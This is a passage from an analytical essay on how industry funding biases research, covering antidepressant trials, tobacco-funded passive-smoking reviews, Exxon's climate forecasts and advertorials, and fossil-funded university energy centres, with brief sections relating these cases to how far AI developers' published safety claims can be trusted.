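Spin here means wording that makes a failed result sound better, such as concluding that the drug works even though it missed the trial's main target. Only 4 of the 77 published trials had a paper that said plainly that the drug had not beaten placebo. Other researchers also cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones, so even a careful reader who followed the references would mostly have found successes.

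Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest the companies were responsible, since weak results for drugs without a sponsor were published almost as often as strong ones. But selective publication also happens without company funding. Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, followed 55 trials of talking therapies for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Thirteen were never published. Adding unpublished data reduced the effect size from 0.52 to 0.39, a 25% reduction, almost the same as for antidepressants. Some of the inflation in the antidepressant record would probably have happened whoever funded the trials.

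The FDA's access to unpublished trials also casts doubt on one of Oostrom's estimates. She calculates that removing the sponsorship effect would lower the approval rate for the drugs in her sample from 77% to 70%. If missing publications cause most of the effect, it is hard to see why approvals would fall, because the FDA already has the unpublished results. Doctors who rely on journals are more likely to be misled.

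### What changed after registration

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. If hidden trials cause much of the sponsorship effect, this policy should have reduced the effect. Oostrom estimates a sponsorship effect of 0.22 for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones. The estimate is 0.19 for unregistered trials and zero for registered ones, but only 12% of arms belonged to registered trials, and the difference between these two estimates is significant only at the 10% level.

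Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with the FDA's files for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. This gap of 0.05 is half the size of the earlier one, and cutting the journal figure by 17% would remove it. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% of the older negative trials by the 2022 paper's count.

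Six of the other negative trials were never published. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a paper that pooled them and did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. The pooled result was statistically significant. Under the planned method, the effect size would have been 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The average gap of 0.05 is a poor guide to any one of the four drugs. Vilazodone's effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals, which is 75% higher. Desvenlafaxine's rose from 0.24 to 0.31, and the other two drugs had almost no inflation. Taking 17% off every published figure would have left vilazodone's far too high and made the two accurate ones too low. The average gap also depends on which doses are included, and a stricter rule gives an average effect size of 0.33 in both sources.

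The list of trials in the update gives a more direct test of registration. Of the 15 negative trials, eight had a registry number. All eight were published, counting the two in the pooled paper, but only one of the seven unregistered trials was. This is strong evidence that registered trials are harder to keep unpublished, though it doesn't show that registration was the cause. The unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies expected less scrutiny. De Vries and colleagues found that every negative trial still unpublished had finished before 2004, while all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later, including nine negative ones, had been published.

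Much else changed in those years. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug trials and led to a public database of results. Companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants, and Turner and colleagues accept that these pressures might have brought substantial improvement without the new rules. Registration also spread slowly, so 2005 does not mark a sharp change. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review of 19 studies, estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

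Evidence from cancer drugs is less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug, even after allowing for trial size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because companies registered their most promising trials first.

Registration also does little about pooling or spin, and registry entries can change. *Brexanolone, zuranolone and related neurosteroid GABAA receptor positive allosteric modulators*, a Cochrane review of drugs for postnatal depression, describes depression scores that disappeared from one trial's registry entry with no record of an amendment. The sponsor, Marinus Pharmaceuticals, replied that it had made the change for clarity because it had not analysed any of those patients at that point in the trial.

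### Why antidepressants may be an unusual case

Sponsorship bias may be worse for antidepressants than for most drugs. Turner and colleagues note that studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also found selective reporting, but less of it. Antidepressants have a fairly small average benefit and about half of their trials fail, so companies have plenty of results to hide. Doctors also score depression by judgement, which leaves more leeway than a laboratory test. But Oostrom points out that it is hard to predict which patients will respond to psychiatric drugs, so companies may find it easier to design a trial that favours their drug in other branches of medicine. None of these comparisons covers whether sponsors also understate harms.

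The effect may also grow with what a company has at stake. Oostrom found larger effects for drugs that were among the first of their class and for drugs prescribed more often in the years after approval, though the link with prescriptions is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Large sales might tempt a company to exaggerate its results, but exaggerated results might also have increased sales.

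Her method also requires drugs that several parties have tested, which tend to be old. Among antidepressants that still had no generic version, no pair of drugs varied in who sponsored the trials.

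## Passive smoking: reviews by authors tied to tobacco companies

The best-supported correction for antidepressants reduces the published benefit by about a quarter. Research on passive smoking has produced a far more dramatic figure, an odds ratio of 88.4. It comes from *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998), which studied review articles on whether passive smoking damages health.

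Barnes and Bero found 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995 by searching two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Two trained assessors graded the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. The same assessors and either Barnes or Bero then classified the conclusions. A review counted as tied to the industry if its authors were known to have received tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

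| | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authors with known industry ties | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Authors without known ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Of the reviews by authors tied to tobacco companies, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. The odds ratio was 88.4 after adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. None of those factors was significantly associated with the conclusion once the analysis included the authors' ties, so careless work does not explain the gap. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, mainly because only two industry-tied reviews did not conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

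### Seven times as likely, not 88

*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a 1998 news item in the BMJ, reported that a review by industry-tied authors was "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. That is impossible, because authors without industry ties reached this conclusion 13% of the time, and even a group that always reached it would be only 7.5 times as likely to do so. Industry-tied authors reached it 94% of the time, so the true risk ratio is about 7. The news item printed both percentages a few lines below the mistake. It also reported that industry-tied authors wrote 31 of the 39 "not harmful" reviews, but they wrote 29 of those and 31 reviews in total.

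The adjusted odds ratio leads to the same answer. *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks* gives the formula, in which p is the share in the comparison group:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

With an odds ratio of 88.4 and p at 0.133, the result is again 7.0.

Some statisticians still prefer the odds ratio. *Rare Distinction and Common Fallacy*, a reader's reply in the BMJ to a letter that had advised against odds ratios for common events, argues that the risk ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of which outcome to count. For the passive-smoking reviews, the risk ratio is about 7 if we count those that found smoke harmless. If we count those that did not, the shares are 87% for authors without tobacco ties and 6% for authors with them, and the ratio is 13.4 before rounding. Multiplying the two ratios gives 94, the odds ratio before adjustment.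 This is a fair defence of the odds ratio, but it is still wrong to report an odds ratio of 88 as "88 times more likely".

The odds ratio is also very sensitive to the result of a single review. If one more of the industry-tied reviews had found passive smoking harmless, the unadjusted odds ratio would have risen from 94 to 195, while the risk ratio would have risen only from 7.0 to 7.3.

Neither ratio directly measures how far to discount a review, but the counts allow a rough calculation. Passive smoking is harmful, so industry-tied authors reached the wrong verdict 94% of the time. Suppose they would always have said "not harmful" if smoke had been harmless. That verdict would then have been only 1.07 times as likely if smoke were harmless as if it were harmful, and should hardly have swayed an undecided reader. The same verdict from authors without known ties could have been up to 7.5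 times as likely if smoke were harmless, which makes it real evidence. The discount on the industry-tied verdicts should therefore have been close to total, although nobody could have calculated this before the science was settled.

### The organisations that paid for doubt

The tobacco industry had been building up its research bodies for decades before these reviews appeared. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. Hill had convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, so that they could amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. As late as 1999 the companies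 maintained that the hazards were unproven, although some of their own scientists privately disagreed.

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988, when passive smoking had become the main threat to the industry. A board of scientists reviewed some of its grants, and most of that work concerned other pollutants, which drew attention away from smoke. Tobacco executives picked the other projects themselves, and those were more likely to produce results that the industry could use against smoking bans. Industry lawyers also had a large say in what research the companies pursued.

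The center also intervened after the results came in. The Dutch research organisation TNO collected data on aircraft cabin air for a study funded by Philip Morris, and removed 21 pages of analysis at the center's request. After Arthur Penn of New York University found that tobacco smoke increased plaque build-up in chickens' arteries, the center refused to fund any more of his work.

Some of the distortion came from study design. In 2003 James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a study, with funding from the center, that found little association between passive smoking and heart disease or lung cancer. The American Cancer Society objected that the participants had enrolled in 1959, when nearly everyone breathed other people's smoke, whether or not they were married to a smoker. If both groups in a comparison were exposed to smoke, even accurate records will show little difference between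 them.

Tobacco companies could use symposia to avoid peer review. Industry lawyers covertly controlled the agenda, the choice of speakers and the publication of the proceedings. *Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke* (Bero, 1994) analysed 297 symposium articles on passive smoking.

Legal settlements closed both research bodies in the late 1990s. In 2006 a US federal court ruled against the tobacco companies in a racketeering case, finding a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public" (quoted in Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023, *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*). The court also banned US-based tobacco companies from recreating such bodies.

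Most of this history is public only because lawsuits forced the release of millions of internal documents. Outsiders lack this kind of access to most other industries, according to a European Environment Agency chapter on the tobacco industry's arguments. The tobacco industry may look uniquely bad partly because its documents are public.

### Funding people who already agree

A company can bias a whole field without changing anyone's mind by finding researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it and paying for them to do more work. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in their paper *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

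Their main example is a class of heart drugs. In the late 1970s many cardiologists thought that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard was cautious, and his group tested drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method. Morganroth, whose views hardly changed, became highly influential. When Winkle began to find deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more. Several company-funded researchers helped to lead that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies had bought them.

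The money may still have influenced them without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement. In it, twenty researchers choose between a drug that succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time.

1. Each researcher measures success in a slightly different way, so the drug looks better by some methods than by others.
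2. In every round, researchers test whichever option they think is better, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs correctly.
3. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods put the drug's success rate above 48%.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the methods of someone already there, and is more likely to copy a person who runs many trials.

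An average researcher starts with about 75 trials per round, and one who gets 100 more from the company is 2.3 times as likely as an unfunded colleague to pass on their methods. Even a little funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. If everyone measured success in the same way, the company had nobody to select and its money made no difference. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made things worse, because company money had already made the researchers it funded productive.

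A simulation can show that selection alone can bias a field, but not how much of a real field's bias came from selection. The tobacco companies did more than select, as TNO's missing pages show. Barnes and Bero's data can't separate the effect of selection from that of the companies' other influence, because a scientist who had always doubted the harm and then accepted an invitation to an industry symposium would count as tied to the industry.

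The distinction matters much less for judging the literature than for judging the authors. Among reviews by authors without known ties, 13% found passive smoking harmless. Adding the industry-tied reviews raises the share to 37%, so a reader who counted reviews on each side would have thought the question was still in dispute. Barnes and Bero suggested that the industry might be "flooding the scientific literature" with reviews on its side, and this would have worked just as well if every author had been sincere.

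### Verdicts and measurements

Barnes and Bero studied reviews, which mostly summarize existing evidence. Authors writing in the same years could read much the same studies, so the gap between their conclusions must come largely from which studies they chose and how they interpreted them. This gap doesn't show whether experiments paid for by tobacco companies reported smaller effects than others, and it can't be used to correct a measured number.

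According to the BMJ, very few of the reviews were systematic. Most had no set method for finding and assessing evidence, which left a lot of room for interpretation. Three-quarters did not disclose who had funded them, so some of the ten "not harmful" reviews by authors with no known industry ties may have had undisclosed ones. In that case, the true gap between the two groups was even wider.

The companies' aim was unusual too. A drug maker needs positive results before it can sell its product, whereas tobacco companies were defending a product that was already on sale and that they had good reason to know was harmful. They benefited as long as the harm remained in doubt. Oil companies' public statements about climate change are a closer parallel than drug trials.

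More recent work suggests that the pattern in conclusions persists. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that served the industry and none drew unfavourable ones. Without a matching figure for independent authors, these percentages don't measure the funding effect. Also, not all tobacco-funded research is about health. Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 industry-funded articles from 2008 to early 2022. Chemistry was the largest field, and public health made up under 2% of the subject listings. China's state tobacco company funded 37% of the articles.

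### E-cigarettes and the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which the US litigation did not bind, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged nearly a billion dollars to it. The foundation presented itself as independent. Legg and colleagues followed it for four years and collected more than 700 documents and other items. Its 2018 funding agreement tied the money to research on "tobacco harm reduction", which includes switching smokers to products such as e-cigarettes. The agreement originally described the foundation as "free from influence" by the company, but this was changed in 2020 to "free from improper influence".

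The foundation's publishing practices were worse than its contract. One journal ran a special issue of nine papers, all by the foundation's staff or grantees, while the editor-in-chief and guest editor had undeclared financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine. For a paper on a platform where authors invite their own reviewers, the foundation invited one of its grantees, who praised the paper without declaring the connection. The other reviewer asked for several changes. Scimex's *Tobacco industry-backed research is still being published* reports that *BMJ Open* retracted a paper after learning that a tobacco company fully funded the foundation behind the paper.

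Legg and colleagues also found examples of all seven kinds of "safe" research that they associate with corporate influence. This part of their case is weaker because two of the three researchers had helped write the list and they had no comparison group. One category, research that treats an industry's products as a solution to a health problem, could also include any study of whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking, regardless of who funded it.

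*Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* (Martínez, Fu and colleagues, 2018) examined 404 publications indexed up to August 2014. Favourable conclusions were more common in publications that disclosed company ties, with an adjusted ratio of 2.23 (interval 1.43 to 3.46). But the most common ties were to pharmaceutical companies, some of which sell rival stop-smoking treatments, and a simple funding effect would have pushed authors with those ties towards unfavourable conclusions. The calculation also excluded the 37% of publications that had no disclosure statement.

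The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025) included 104 studies. Of the 97 that reported their funding, 16 had links to the tobacco or vaping industry. The team compared quit rates for nicotine e-cigarettes with those for alternatives, then recalculated the results without the industry-funded trials. Each of the three main comparisons included only one such trial.

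| Nicotine e-cigarettes compared with | All trials | Without the industry-funded trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nicotine patches, gum and similar | 1.55 (1.28 to 1.88) | 1.66 (1.33 to 2.07) |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 1.34 (1.06 to 1.70) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.65) |
| Behavioural support only, or no support | 1.78 (1.42 to 2.25) | 1.54 (1.31 to 1.82) |

The first ratio rises, although the review's text gives it as 1.60 after the removal. The other two fall. The biggest change, about one fewer successful quitter per hundred people, comes from dropping a trial funded by the e-cigarette maker Juul. None of the removals changed the review's interpretation.

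This procedure shows whether a conclusion depends on industry money. It doesn't measure the funding effect, because removing one trial from a pool of seven to eleven can't reveal much about how sponsored trials differ in general. The "industry" label is also loose, since the trial removed from the second comparison lists an Italian anti-smoking league as its funder. The review is mostly about whether people quit, so it provides little evidence on the long-term harms that a tobacco company would have most reason to play down.

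Still, Lindson and colleagues worked from randomised trials, preferred chemical tests of whether people had stopped smoking, and counted anyone who dropped out as still smoking. Those rules leave a sponsor much less freedom to influence the conclusion than an essay-style review of whether passive smoking is harmful. The amount of judgement a review involves may affect its bias as much as which industry pays for it.

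### Which AI statements come close

Passive smoking is the most extreme case available for comparison, because the industry's survival depended on one broad question, rival companies worked together to obscure the answer, and the review format let authors conclude almost anything. Nothing comparable to the 2006 judgment or the tobacco archive has emerged about AI developers, so applying the tobacco discount to everything they publish would assume a conspiracy without comparable evidence.

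Among developers' own results, the closest match to the 106 reviews is an overall verdict that a model poses little danger, if the company chose the evidence, interpreted it and withheld part of it. Opinion pieces and literature reviews by academics whom technology companies fund could be even closer, since industrial selection requires only that companies keep supporting people who already think the risks are small. A benchmark score has almost nothing in common with the reviews, because it leaves little to interpretation and outsiders can often check it.

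Even then, the comparison applies only when AI developers offer reassurance, as tobacco companies did when they denied that their product was dangerous. AI developers often say that their products are dangerous. A tobacco company's admission of harm would have been powerful evidence because it so clearly went against the company's interests. Anthropic's warning to investors about its own safety threshold deserves less weight than such an admission, since it may also be salesmanship.

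## Oil and gas: company climate forecasts, public statements and funded university centres

Some tobacco companies' scientists privately disagreed with what their employers told the public about smoking. Something similar happened at the oil company Exxon over climate change. Exxon's scientists wrote down numerical forecasts, so researchers can check them against later temperatures and measure the gap between the company's internal science and its public statements.

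In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature projection they could find in documents by the company's scientists from 1977 to 2003. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.) They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

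### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Supran and colleagues tested each projection in three steps.

1. They turned the graph or table into numbers and kept the years from its publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came first.
2. They fitted a straight line to the projected temperatures and another to the observed ones, which gave two rates of warming per decade.
3. They counted the projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero.

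A good climate model can fail this test if its users misjudge how much coal, oil and gas people will burn. A second test therefore compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause. If a document gave no figure for forcing, Supran and colleagues calculated it from the concentration of carbon dioxide at the start (C₀) and in each later year (C):

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀) watts per square metre

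Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying this by a projection's warming per unit of forcing gives the warming that the projection implies for doubled carbon dioxide. Supran and colleagues compared this warming with the same quantity calculated from observations.

| Projections consistent with observations | Counting every emissions scenario | Counting each graph or table once |
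|---|---:|---:|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given forcing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The study's headline finding, that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, covers both tests, but both percentages come from the first test. They differ only in what counts as one projection.

This scoring method favours vague forecasts, because a projection with a wide margin of error is easier to reconcile with whatever happens. Neither graph that failed the first test had error bars. An Exxon projection from 1982, which the company marked as proprietary and circulated to its managers, narrowly failed although it tracked later temperatures well.

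Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which measures accuracy more directly. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming a constant temperature scores zero. For warming over time, the 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. An earlier assessment of 18 academic and government projections found an average of 69%.

Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, and the academic and government ones averaged 0.19 ± 0.03 °C. There is no sign that Exxon's scientists produced the low forecasts an oil company would presumably have preferred. The two groups weren't fully separate, given the academic co-authors, and two projections belonged to both sets, but removing them made almost no difference.

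The surviving memos could also be a biased sample, since journalists uncovered many of them while investigating the company. But ExxonMobil has also published internal documents, and it would have had good reason to include any lower forecasts. Two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check their scoring, which is fairly easy to do because it uses public documents and temperature records.

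### What the company told the public

The company's public statements were much less accurate. A 1988 Exxon memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Yet the company's projections had a margin of error of about 21%, not far above the 16% for academic ones, and excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. In 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide concentrations of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models "simply are not that good". Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3 °C.

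Quotations like these are easy to pick selectively. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, had already compared 187 documents more systematically. These included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion pieces, that ran in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. One of the two researchers classified every document by whether it accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, doubted it, or did both. Both researchers classified a random sample of 36 of the documents and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

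| Type of document | Number with a position | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Twenty-one of the 26 advertorials expressed only doubt. One from 1997 argued that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Another from 2000 used a graph of past sea temperatures that Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had published in *Science*. Keigwin called this use of the data "very misleading" because the graph covered only the Sargasso Sea.

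The 80% figure for internal documents depends on a debatable choice. Supran and Oreskes considered it reasonable to doubt that the world was warming up to 1990, and to doubt the human cause up to 1995, so they set those doubts aside. This is fair to the scientists, who were writing before the evidence was settled, but it understates the doubt in the documents. When those doubts are counted, only 17% of the internal documents accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, while 61% expressed both acceptance and doubt, and 22% expressed only doubt.

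Nearly all the internal documents date from before 1990, whereas most of the doubting advertorials came later. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison, because papers and advertorials from the same years contradicted each other. Even counting early doubts, only 3 of the 47 papers expressed nothing but doubt, and an advertorial was about 13 times as likely to do so. Oil-company money funded both, so the difference lay in their audience and purpose and wasn't a funding effect in the usual sense.

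### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil has responded to the wider accusations by denying that it suppressed climate research and pointing to more than 50 peer-reviewed papers by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes largely accept this and agree that the company's researchers kept up with the science of their time, but they object to what the company told the public.

A company vice president published a more specific response, Swarup (2020), *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. According to *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020), Swarup objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3% of the available advertorials. The objection is weak because at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on human-caused warming. Supran and Oreskes later extended their analysis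 to 1,448 advertisements and reported that the result became stronger.

Swarup also made a stronger objection, that the study failed to separate Exxon from Mobil. The early climate research was largely Exxon's, while the advertorials from before the 1999 merger were Mobil's. Nine of the 21 advertorials that expressed doubt appeared in 1997 alone, so part of the contrast is between one company's scientists and another company's publicity. Supran and Oreskes reply that Mobil knew the science too. They cite a 1983 Mobil report which said that doubling carbon dioxide could cause 1.7 to 3.3 °C of warming, although it also stressed how uncertain the effects were. The merged company also kept questioning the science in public, so the objection weakens the 2017 study's figures more than its conclusion.

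Swarup's comment relied partly on a critical review that ExxonMobil had hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communication researcher, to write for its defence against lawsuits. The comment did not disclose the payment. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped to pay for Supran and Oreskes's original study, and they disclosed this along with later speaking and writing fees.

### Discounting the channel

The Exxon case is a reason not to apply one discount to everything a company produces. A reader in 1985 who assumed that oil-company scientists were understating global warming, and raised their forecasts to compensate, would have made good forecasts worse. A reader who trusted the 1997 advertorials would have underestimated warming. The 1982 projection came from Exxon's planning department, and the company's managers had a use for accurate forecasts, whereas the advertorials were meant to influence opinion.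 The discount should therefore depend on the channel through which a claim reaches the public, not on the laboratory that produced it. Antidepressant research showed a milder version of this pattern, since the same companies' trials looked better in journals than in the regulator's files.

This suggests trusting the measurements an AI developer uses to make its own decisions more than the statements it writes to persuade investors or the public. But outsiders usually see those measurements only when the company releases them. Journalists made Exxon's memos widely known in 2015, decades after the company's scientists wrote them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose to publish its staff poll and its record of pretraining loss. Both may be sound, but neither gives readers the kind of access that the Exxon memos did, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what else it could have released.

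### The tone of university energy centres

Oil and gas companies also pay for research at universities, where the evidence of bias is much weaker. The main attempt to measure it is Almond, Du and Papp (2022), *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*. They examined reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada to see whether centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas. Natural gas was a good test case because its place in climate policy is disputed. It burns more cleanly than coal or oil, but it is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

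Almond and colleagues extracted 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources and scored them with VADER, a program that rates words using a dictionary of positive and negative terms. It combines the word ratings, using some rules for context, into a sentence score between −1 and +1. By VADER's convention, a score of 0.05 or higher is positive.

University centres that relied heavily on fossil-fuel money wrote significantly more positively about gas than other centres did. They were as positive about gas as two American gas-industry groups, and much less positive about wind and hydropower than about gas. Centres that depended less on fossil-fuel money wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The fossil-funded centres also wrote more positively when they named the companies that funded them.

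The comparison is between only 26 centres, so the evidence is weaker than the count of more than a million sentences suggests. Three of the centres, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had received particularly large donations from the industry. Adding more sentences gives a more precise measure of each centre's tone, but it can't show whether money or something else makes a few centres different from the rest.

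### The objections from Columbia

The most detailed criticism is Bordoff and Heal (2025), *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*. Neither critic is neutral. Jason Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the criticised centres, and Geoffrey Heal is a professor elsewhere at Columbia. Douglas Almond also teaches at Columbia, in the school that houses the centre. Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens (2026), in *A tale of two discourses*, cite student researchers who traced $15 million of industry money to the centre. The centre says contributions are general gifts that it can spend as it chooses, apart from rare sponsored projects, which it labels. If so, the donors have less formal control over the centre's work than a drug company has over its own trial.

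Their main objection is that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. They gave it the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", and it returned a very positive 0.735. They then asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in each of the 1,556 sentences about natural gas from Columbia's reports. VADER had rated 68% positive, 16% neutral and 16% negative. ChatGPT rated 24% positive, 65% neutral and 11% negative.

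About a third of the 1,556 "sentences" were tables, page headers, references and other fragments left over from converting PDF files to text, and VADER rated almost 80% of them as positive. One item that scored 0.56 just gave a researcher's job title, which included the words "Natural Gas". Removing these fragments would lower VADER's positive share for Columbia only from 68% to about 62%.

These faults make VADER a poor guide to how favourably any one centre writes about gas, but the difference between centres could still be real, because a tool that misreads every centre's reports in the same way can still detect a difference. In their response, Bordoff and Heal used ChatGPT only on Columbia's sentences. Running it on the reports of all 26 centres, for renewables as well as gas, would be a much better test.

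Their complaint about the comparison group is more damaging. Columbia's centre writes about energy markets, security and foreign policy, while many of the centres with less industry money concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report about Russia's gas exports will discuss gas in different terms from a report about methane leaks, so the difference in tone might come from the subject of the reports and not from funding. They suggest comparing Columbia with bodies such as the Council on Foreign Relations or Harvard's Belfer Center.

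But funding may also influence the choice of subject. Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, describe a count of 82 publications from industry-sponsored centres at Rice and Oxford. Of these, 74 were about financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and five were about renewable energy. If companies support centres because they study gas markets instead of methane, comparing only reports on the same subject would remove the confounding but would also miss the industry's influence on which subjects are studied. Comparisons of matched drug trials have the same limitation.

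Bordoff and Heal also accuse Almond and colleagues of passing over inconvenient results. In *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), a shorter critique they submitted to *Nature Climate Change*, they point out that the centres with less fossil funding were more favourable to oil. Those centres were also more positive about gas than about wind. Most of the companies involved earn far more from oil than from gas, so the oil result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that money buys praise for the funder's product. It would be easier to explain if companies mainly wanted universities to endorse gas as a transition fuel, but that would need its own evidence.

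The centre's web page, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, lists a September 2025 paper, "Funding Sources and Research Conclusions". The paper concludes that the 2022 analysis does not support the claim that funding influences the centre's research. Almond and colleagues had apparently published no answer by early December 2026. Bordoff and Heal also note that the 2022 analysis claimed no causal evidence. Later writers sometimes drop that caution. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, cite the analysis among research showing that such funding shapes what academics produce. The 2022 analysis is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it can't be used to set a discount, because a difference in sentence scores doesn't translate into an error in any research finding.

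### How little anyone has measured

There is little other evidence. Hiltner and colleagues searched for English-language work on the industry's ties to universities and found 14 academic publications and 21 reports by campaigners, students and other groups. Only three of the 14 evaluated how the ties affected research or students. In a separate search of one large database, they found about 14,000 items on research funding and either bias or conflicts of interest, of which seven mentioned fossil fuels and most of those seven were irrelevant. Although they are plainly critical of the industry, they describe causal evidence of bias as limited.

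Even their summary of the 2022 energy-centres study by Almond and colleagues is not fully reliable. It lists Harvard among the heavily funded centres and dates the reports to 2009–2010, whereas Almond and colleagues name Columbia and refer to reports up to 2020.

The other two studies of consequences are an ethnography of engineering students in Qatar and a 2008 study by the legal scholar Shireen Barday, which comes closer to a conventional test of funding's effect. Barday examined law-review articles about punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. Authors with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended these awards, while authors with corporate funding argued against them.

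Exxon was the most common funder outside the universities. It was then appealing a $5 billion award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and its lawyers cited articles without telling the courts that Exxon had funded them. The contrast is strong, but the articles are legal arguments, so, like the passive-smoking reviews, they can't show how far a sponsor shifts a measured number. Exxon may also have chosen scholars who already opposed such awards, which would be industrial selection.

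Researchers can't study the effects of this funding much better while universities keep its sources private. Almond and colleagues found that only 23% of the reports from the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres between 2009 and 2020 listed their funders. Inside Climate News, in *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*, reports that about 45% of the more than $1 billion raised by MIT's Energy Initiative since 2006 came from oil and gas companies, but researchers can't link that total to particular findings. Emily Eaton, a co-author of the Hiltner review and a professor at the University of Regina in Canada, spent more than three years trying to learn which companies funded fossil-fuel and climate research there. The university released the documents in 2021, after a court ruled against it.

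## Developers who test their own products: school programmes, hospital software, algorithms and cars

An AI developer can score its own model, whereas an oil company that pays for a university centre has to influence research through other people. The makers of school programmes, hospital software, data-analysis methods and cars can also test their own products, and researchers have compared the makers' figures with outsiders' figures in all four fields.

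### Tests that fit the product

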